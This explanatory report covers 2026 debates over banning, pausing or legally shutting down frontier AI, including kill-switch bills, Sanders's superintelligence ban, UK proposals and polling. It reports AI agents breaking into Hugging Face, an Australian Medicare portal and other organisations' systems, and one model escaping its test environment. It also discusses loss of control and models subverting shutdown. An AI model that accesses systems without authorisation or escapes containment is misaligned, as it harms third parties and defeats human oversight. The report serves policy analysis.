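# Banning or Limiting Advanced AI, and Whether a Society Could Switch It Off

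## What banning, limiting and turning off AI mean

In September 2026 members of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, asked for a law that would let ministers shut down an AI system in an emergency. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed it as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, arguing that the government had no clear legal power to order such a shutdown. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that he presented the amendment as a last defence against a "runaway system". The government rejected the proposal on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026), a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

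The peers had asked about a single malfunctioning system, and the spokesperson answered about AI in general. People often misunderstand each other in this way, because "turning off AI" can mean anything from stopping one program on one computer to closing data centres on every continent. "Banning AI" is almost as vague. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability across most domains. Some campaigners and legislators want governments to ban the most advanced systems outright, while most ministers would rather let development continue under rules.

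### The incidents of 2026

Legislators took up the question after several AI systems accessed computers without permission. Many of these systems were agents, which act by themselves, for example by running software or using websites.

On 21 July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. It then began a review with outside advisers and brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, its competitor Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and urged other laboratories to check their own records (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). On 5 August Meta said that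 one of its models had hacked another company during a security test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). By early September the office of US senator Bernie Sanders was citing all three companies' incidents in support of a bill to ban superintelligence (MeriTalk, 2026).

The Australian case happened first but came to light last. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September. His government set up a taskforce to examine whether anyone had committed an offence and whether Australian law is suited to such systems, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister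 says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

The direct harm in Australia was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Albanese complained more about the delay. OpenAI spotted the June activity in August and notified the government on 10 September. Anthropic also found its three cases late, by going back through transcripts of old tests. Both companies had difficulty noticing what a model had done, and by the time they did, there was probably nothing left running to switch off, so any plan for emergency shutdowns has to account for late detection.

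The public seems to have heard about the incidents anyway. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites polling from after the summer in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half said development should pause.

### What there is to stop

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers stored on a computer. A company sets those numbers by training the model. It runs text, computer code and other material through the model, which predicts what comes next, and software adjusts the numbers slightly after each attempt to improve later predictions. Further rounds of training reward useful answers and completed tasks. Training occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

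When training ends, the company has the model's weights, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as billions of numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run their own copy. The weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto chips and sends them a question or a task. Running a trained model this way is called inference. Many copies of the same weights can run at once, in several data centres and for different customers. The developer need not own the data centres. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, also provides it with compute.

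Most customers never have a copy of the model's weights. They use a website or an app, or they connect their own software to the company's computers through an application programming interface (API). A bank that builds a customer-service tool on Claude, for example, sends each question to a data centre and receives text back. Rozenshtein points out that a model served over an API never leaves Anthropic's servers, so the company can cut off its customers at any moment. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run a copy that the developer cannot take back.

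A developer can abandon a training run, end the copies that are running, or refuse customers' requests while leaving the copies in place. The operator of a data centre can cut the power, which also stops everything else on the same machines. Deleting the weights is the only permanent step, and only if no other copy exists. A shutdown capability is the technical means to do these things, while a shutdown power is a government's legal authority to order them. Either can exist without the other. Clement-Jones complained that British ministers lacked the authority, but a government could also pass a law and then discover that nobody had built the technical means.

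### From voluntary promises to a ban

The weakest form of control is a company's own promise. Major developers have said they would halt or pause development if their technology became difficult to operate safely or advanced faster than their safeguards. They do sometimes stop a model without being told to. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that in July OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it got out of its test environment and posted material on a public website. But a company that makes such a promise also decides when it applies, and loses money and falls behind competitors if it keeps its word. Sanders's office told MeriTalk that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their statements.

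Limits are rules that let development continue under conditions such as testing, licensing, reporting or restricted use. Some developers favour them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. The United States had no such system in the summer of 2026. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complained that the country lacked both a trusted process for evaluating frontier models and proportionate remedies for any problems found, so it relied on blunt tools.

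A "kill switch" law can also allow measures short of a full shutdown. Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to Ted Lieu's office in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to throttle a model's capabilities, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down completely, depending on the threat.

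A pause is a ban that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met, while a ban proper has no fixed end. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar on 3 September, contains both. It would permanently forbid superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is operating and has set safety rules. The bill's summary defines superintelligence more broadly than most people do, as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a post in which Sanders described something narrower, a mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control.

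A ban on superintelligence forbids something that developers might build later, and a pause on development can leave every model now in service running. Neither provides a way to respond when a model already in use starts to cause damage. A shutdown power does. Because it addresses this separate problem, it has no fixed place between limits and a pause, and a legislature can add it to any of the other measures. A licensing authority needs some way to act against a company that breaks its conditions, and enforcing a ban requires some way to stop violators. The agency in Sanders's bill would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built.

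Politicians combine these measures. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the House of Commons, proposed "last-resort powers" over data centres and the AI systems they run, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported that he also planned a separate bill, supported by the campaign group ControlAI, to halt the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI also supports the AI Kill Switch Act. But people can support that act and still want the industry to grow quickly. Mark Beall, who heads a group called the AI Policy Network, defended it by saying that brakes are the reason cars go fast. Anthropic, which sells frontier models, has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in statute.

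### Four meanings of "off"

Frazier objected in October that lawmakers who call for kill switches had not made clear what a switch would shut off. They could mean at least four different things, and whether a society could shut it off depends on which one they mean.

The smallest thing to turn off is one running copy, such as a single agent working on a single task. Its operator ends the process, much as one closes a program on a laptop, and the other copies keep running. This is usually easy if the operator notices the problem and controls the machines the copy runs on. But stopping one copy may not help much. More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios, so ending any one of them would have changed little. It would be harder to stop a system that had spread to other people's computers or could resist its operators. This is called loss of control,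 meaning that AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. In a Lords debate published by Westminster Brief, one peer predicted that superintelligent machines "simply would not allow us to pull the plug out". That forecast concerns systems more capable than those in the incidents of 2026, and nobody can yet test it directly.

The next case is turning off one company's model, meaning every copy that the company runs. This happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's two most powerful models, in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew the two models from everyone, while its other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on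 the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disputed the government's reasons but obeyed. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

So a government can turn off one company's model quickly, at least when the company is within its reach and willing to comply. Whether people can manage without the model is a separate question. Dependence here means the harm that follows if an AI system stops, given the substitutes available at that moment. A fallback is a person, an older system or another supplier able to take over. In June many customers had one, because they could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's. The 18 days without Fable 5 are therefore weak evidence about what would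 happen if the substitutes stopped too.

Turning off all frontier models in one country is closer to what the British government had in mind when it refused. The authorities would have to stop the models in domestic data centres and block services that run abroad. Sobel's amendment deals mainly with the data centres. A model on American servers would stay available to British users until someone cut the connection or the company withdrew it, and open-weight models would keep running on private machines that no official has a list of. Ministers could probably make the best-known services hard to reach, but they could not stop development in other countries. Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) takes its title from that objection.

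The answer is different in Washington, which has authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The order of 12 June cut British users off from two models, and no British minister had any part in it. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, argues that by relying on foreign suppliers the UK has already handed other governments and companies a kill switch over its infrastructure and economy. He sells an alternative to those suppliers, but others share his worry. In a survey by the technology company Proton, cited in ITPro's report on the Lords amendment, 74% of respondents were concerned about losing access to services.

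The broadest measure is a halt, a coordinated worldwide stop to developing and deploying frontier models. No government has the authority to order one. The United States could bind its own companies, but it would need China's agreement to stop Chinese developers, and both would need some way to deal with weights that people have already downloaded. Sanders's bill would begin to address the lack of authority by directing the US government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against development elsewhere. A halt would also stop every competing frontier model at once, removing the substitutes that softened the June shutdown and leaving customers to turn to people and older systems. That disruption would make a threat to order a halt harder to believe, because a shutdown is credible if it is technically possible, lawful, and limited enough in its harms that others expect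 a government to go through with it. Withdrawing two models for 18 days met those conditions well enough for the US government to do it, but as of December 2026 a worldwide halt does not meet the legal one.

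## Who wants a ban, who wants limits, and why

Many people want governments to agree to ban building superintelligence anywhere, which is narrower than a worldwide halt. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published their best-known text, a single sentence, on 22 October 2025. Hardin (2026) quotes it in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want nobody to be allowed to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

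The signatories are an unusually mixed group. They include five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures.

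The signatories don't all agree on what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners requested in 2023. The prohibition is strictly a pause, because it would end once scientists agreed and the public consented. But it could last indefinitely, because the signatories set no date and did not say who would judge whether those conditions had been met.

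### The case for a ban

Campaigners rely heavily on what people inside the AI companies say. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. Coxon's departure makes marketing a poor explanation for his warning, though some critics dismiss such warnings as marketing because they make the product sound powerful.

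Campaigners think that learning from accidents, as governments usually do when they regulate an industry, would fail with superintelligence, because people who had lost control of such a system might never get a chance to correct the mistake. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, cites a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, about "irreversible loss of control" in the worst case. He doubts that companies can stop by themselves, because each feels compelled to keep up with the others, but he thinks governments can. He points to two precedents, a nuclear arms treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's countries have ratified. He also argues that no military power has an interest in losing control of its own weapons.

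ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, has turned this argument into draft laws. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti calls on governments to ban swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. He says he does not oppose AI in general, which he calls vital for defence, science and the economy.

In December 2025 more than 100 UK parliamentarians backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, by a Labour contributor, went further that month and urged the government to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. It pointed out that Labour had promised binding regulation of the leading developers in its election manifesto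 but had not introduced a bill.

On 11 September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill, which would ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the country to seeking an international ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted that bills from individual members rarely become law, and judged that this one was unlikely to get far without the government's help.

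In the United States, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar add an argument about power. According to Common Dreams, Sanders told reporters that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" should not write their own rules, and compared slowing down to easing off the accelerator when driving towards a cliff. Casar stressed that their bill targets recursive self-improvement, meaning AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The two men wanted the bill to be a priority if Democrats won the November midterms, which they did. But Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, calculates that overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need dozens of Republican votes to pass a ban over Trump's veto.

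Supporters of a ban disagree about how much to stop. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in 2023, wants an international pause on training the most powerful general models, including ones well short of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Because nobody knows which training run would produce one, the institute wants governments to stop development well before that point. ControlAI's narrower proposal would let companies keep improving other AI.

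They also differ on method. Hunt hopes for a treaty that nearly every country would join, as with chemical weapons. Miotti rejects a global regulator and prefers a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and deter everyone else from building it. His plan could start with fewer members, but it relies on threats against countries that stay outside.

### The case for limits

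British ministers have given three reasons for preferring limits to a ban: under a ban, development would move abroad; the country would lose AI's benefits; and any measure must be proportionate to the risk. These reasons have different weaknesses, though people often treat them as one.

In September, the Cabinet Office relied on the first argument when it rejected the peers' proposal for a shutdown power. It is a good argument against a ban in Britain alone, but a much weaker one against an international ban, which the 70 parliamentarians want Britain to pursue. It also counts somewhat against limits, since a company can move abroad to avoid British testing rules as easily as to avoid a British ban.

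The second reason is what AI could do for the country. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) listed economic growth, medical breakthroughs, better public services and stronger national security. He does not want Britain to watch the next technological revolution "happen elsewhere". Most campaigners accept that AI offers these benefits and say that a ban on superintelligence would leave them intact. The disagreement is over whether the largest benefits require the most capable systems. A ban would sacrifice little if ordinary frontier models can help to cure the major diseases, but if only something much more capable can do it, more people will die with every year of delay. Nobody knows yet which is true.

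Officials told LBC that they were exploring further targeted interventions against the most significant risks. Narayan explained in his statement why they did not consider a ban proportionate. He wrote that all the summer's reported incidents began in testing or development environments, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. If so, the sensible response is to require those practices.

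Narayan's account does not cover the Medicare breach, because he gave it three days before OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach. He acknowledged that every organisation whose systems the agents reached had met its own country's security standards, so compliance did not prevent the break-ins, although better practice by the developers might have. Campaigners would say that he is measuring the wrong thing, because a ban is meant to prevent a much larger harm than any that has happened so far.

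Ministers have since become more worried. In October Narayan said it was likely, "if not inevitable", that AI would breach Britain's cyber defences, as LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines* reported. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point" at which it could start to cause significant harm. He read from a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that he admitted needing persuasion to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and said he was now "extremely relieved" that he had.

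Burnham still did not propose a ban. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check developers' work. The public must be confident that AI does good and is kept from bad actors. He summed up the guardrails in the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

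Taken literally, that principle rules out what Miotti wants to ban, since he defines superintelligence as something that no human can control. Casar uses almost the same words when he calls for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control". But campaigners want the law to forbid such a system before anyone tries to build it, while Burnham would let developers continue and rely on experts to notice if humans are losing control.

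Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, takes a position between the two. He wants a treaty for the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", which would allow companies to build it under international rules.

### Company heads, markets and Trump

Several people who run AI companies also want governments to be able to slow AI development if necessary. In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, but does not ask for a slowdown now. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

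Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the larger request in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted as a determined group. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

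He proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their promises. Anthropic has already committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

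Amodei says this does not mean halting training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that in a second essay, on 30 November, he described stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he believes his company can build it safely. He did suggest that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

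Other company heads supported him in shorter statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

Miotti replied that slowing down would do "nothing" about the threat of extinction. That is too strong, since researchers might learn something useful in the extra time, but Amodei cannot show that a year or two would be enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race would suit the company in front, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without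 sacrificing their commercial advantage.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks coordination is unnecessary. He argues that each company already has good reasons to be careful, because people won't use agents that disobey them and companies are liable if their systems cause harm. As an example, he says Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Zuckerberg also supports independent evaluators.

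This works best when the customer is the person at risk. Hugging Face was not the customer in July, and neither was the company that Meta's own model hacked during a test. Liability can cover such cases if the victim finds out and the developer can afford to pay. It offers little protection against a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, and none against extinction. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, is less cautious than Zuckerberg and has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

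In September, Trump opposed any government restraint on AI. He told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Common Dreams noted that he seemed unaware of the technical meaning of "superintelligence", since he was proposing it as a better name for AI in general. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Yet in June his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which suggests that he objects more to permanent rules than to government intervention.

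Some researchers reject the fear of runaway machine intelligence that campaigners and many company heads share. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a French computer scientist who has long criticised such predictions, considers dependence on AI a more concrete danger than machines with a will of their own. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would not address the main problem, which comes from models that people already use. But the two dangers are connected, because a society that cannot manage without its AI systems will hesitate to switch them off, even when one is out of control.

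### What the public wants

Nearly everyone in this dispute can cite a poll in their favour, partly because the answers depend so much on the question. From 13 to 15 September 2026 the polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico. The two main options were that AI is good enough already and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that work should continue for the sake of significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reported that between 31% and 40% wanted to continue, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Even Trump's 2024 voters leaned towards a pause, by 44% to 40%.

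The next day YouGov began interviewing 2,051 American adults for CBS News. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few thought AI should be stopped completely. They preferred to slow it down, and most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Opinion almost certainly didn't change overnight, so many people who choose a pause over carrying on as before would probably be content with a slowdown if offered one.

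Polls also differ on how many people think AI is moving too fast. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) cites a September poll in which half of voters held that view. Wiblin cites 67%, with only 2% saying that AI is advancing too slowly.

Support for AI safety can be lower when a poll question names a drawback. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely US voters with a margin of error of 4 points, 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation when asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten American adults told AP-NORC that the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. When Public First asked whether people would accept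 their country falling behind in exchange for safety, 53% of Britons and Canadians said yes, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). The comparison is rough because the polls covered different populations. Naming a drawback doesn't always lower support, though, as Wiblin cites a finding that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

Campaigners sometimes claim more than their polls support. The Future of Life Institute released an American survey with its 2025 statement. In the survey, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the summary quoted in *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) describes as "fast, unregulated development". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that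 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But that 95% includes everyone who had no opinion or would be happy with fast development under some rules.

Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). This doesn't contradict the other polls, because someone can like a chatbot and still want its makers to slow down. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told reporters that people's fear of AI is outpacing their experience with it, because a third of Politico's respondents had never or hardly ever used it. People can reasonably worry about a technology they don't use. But they would also notice least if it stopped, so their support for a pause is a poor guide to how the public would react to losing a service it relies on.

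### What the disagreement turns on

The participants disagree about how likely a loss of control is. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider disaster almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, Hubinger puts the likelihood above 10%, and the AI Security Institute says it is highly uncertain. But a person's estimate of the risk does not by itself determine whether they support a ban. When Hubinger gave his estimate, he was working for a company that builds frontier models and said he believed it was trying its best. Most people would accept large sacrifices to remove a 10% chance of extinction, if they were confident that a ban would remove it.

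That depends partly on whether others would follow. Hunt recalls that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did too. The employees who signed the July statement complained that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. People who think this way need to trust that others would also slow down, so a reliable way to check compliance could change what they do. It would not change the mind of Huang or anyone else who wants to go faster regardless of what competitors do.

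People also disagree, as a matter of values, about who should have to prove what. The 2025 statement would bar developers from building superintelligence until they have convinced both scientists and the public. Amodei would make them pass a safety assessment before they train or use an advanced model. The British government expects anyone who proposes a restriction to show that it is proportionate, and Zuckerberg would leave much of the oversight to customers and the courts, which act after something has gone wrong. People who are more afraid of an irreversible mistake want proof earlier. The demand for public consent is separate from safety, since someone who believes superintelligence would be perfectly safe could still think that a few companies have no right to build it without asking the public.

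Both a ban and limits also require recognising a dangerous system before it does damage. If tests could do this reliably, governments could approve the safe models and block the rest, and the case for a general ban would be much weaker. If they can't, assessors will sometimes approve a dangerous model, and legislators will have to set a ban's threshold low enough to catch some harmless ones. The summer's evidence is discouraging. Narayan wrote that agents had acted in ways their operators did not anticipate, and that some models continued to treat their environment as a simulation after they had reached the real internet. One of the incidents happened at the AI Security Institute during its own testing.

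## How to define what a ban forbids

A law against superintelligence has to describe something nobody has built, clearly enough that a company can tell whether it is breaking the law and a prosecutor can prove a violation. The most detailed attempt so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the US Senate). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced it with a short summary on 3 September 2026, and had narrowed their definition of superintelligence by the time they introduced the full text on 23 September. But the bill also forbids a second, much larger class of systems, which may include models people use today.

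### The Senate bill

Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to forbid any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A system that matches people in most domains without exceeding them would be banned under the first definition but not the second.

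The press release also leaves out the words about easy modification. Those words mattered because a model can gain abilities after training, for instance when someone connects it to new software or gives it more time to work on a problem. Without that wording, a developer could build a model that falls just short of the forbidden abilities and leave customers to add them.

The bill's alternative definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The sponsors give overthrowing the federal government as an example. Their summary had said "overthrowing or undermining", which is much broader, because a program that writes convincing propaganda might undermine a government without being able to overthrow it.

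The narrower wording matters less than it seems, because the bill also forbids systems well short of superintelligence. It bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six such traits. Del Schlangen, who examined the text for the libertarian magazine Reason in November, quotes the first as a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". Another is getting round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

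Any one of these traits makes a system illegal, and some of them are common. The capacity to deceive humans, read literally, includes a poker program's ability to bluff.

In the summary, a new federal agency would have supervised the removal of dangerous capabilities. The bill keeps that task but also makes it illegal to have a system with such capabilities. The sponsors had hinted at this on the day of the summary, when *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) put systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" under the ban.

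Under the ban Schlangen describes, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a precursor trait, internally or externally. The word "internally" matters because developers often use their most capable models themselves before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. "Possess" would cover anyone with a copy of the weights, including a hobbyist who downloaded an open-weight model years earlier, and "fund" could cover investors.

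The pause is separate from both prohibitions and applies to "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as AI trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. According to Stan, the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The president could therefore shorten the pause by filling the department quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

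After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

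Company decision-makers, and individuals unaffiliated with a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent to break the law, because recklessness would be enough. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a substantial risk and going ahead anyway.

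### The British bill

Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Bill is the British counterpart. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, so the group's draft and Sobel's bill are essentially one proposal. Sobel introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill. Stan quotes its central prohibition, on "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". "Operation" would cover a British company that runs a system someone else trained. The Senate bill also forbids possession and funding.

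ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, defines the systems to be banned by the loss of human control. This definition is closer to what campaigners fear than one based on human performance, because it would not cover a brilliant system that reliably obeyed its operators. But a law based on control would be difficult to apply in advance. Developers of very capable systems generally believe they can control them, and the surest way to find out whether they are wrong is to run the systems.

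### Drawing the line by capability

The main definition in S. 5493 is based on capability, as is the one the Future of Life Institute attached to its 2025 statement, but the institute's is much harder for a system to meet. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A ban using this definition would allow a system that was better than every living mathematician and programmer but mediocre at running a business. The Senate bill might forbid that system, depending on what counts as a domain and whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert.

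Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* reported on a definition of human-level AI proposed in 2025 by a large group of researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks. Legislators could adopt a definition like that and name the tests that go with it. Proof of a breach would then be a set of test scores, which a court could at least examine.

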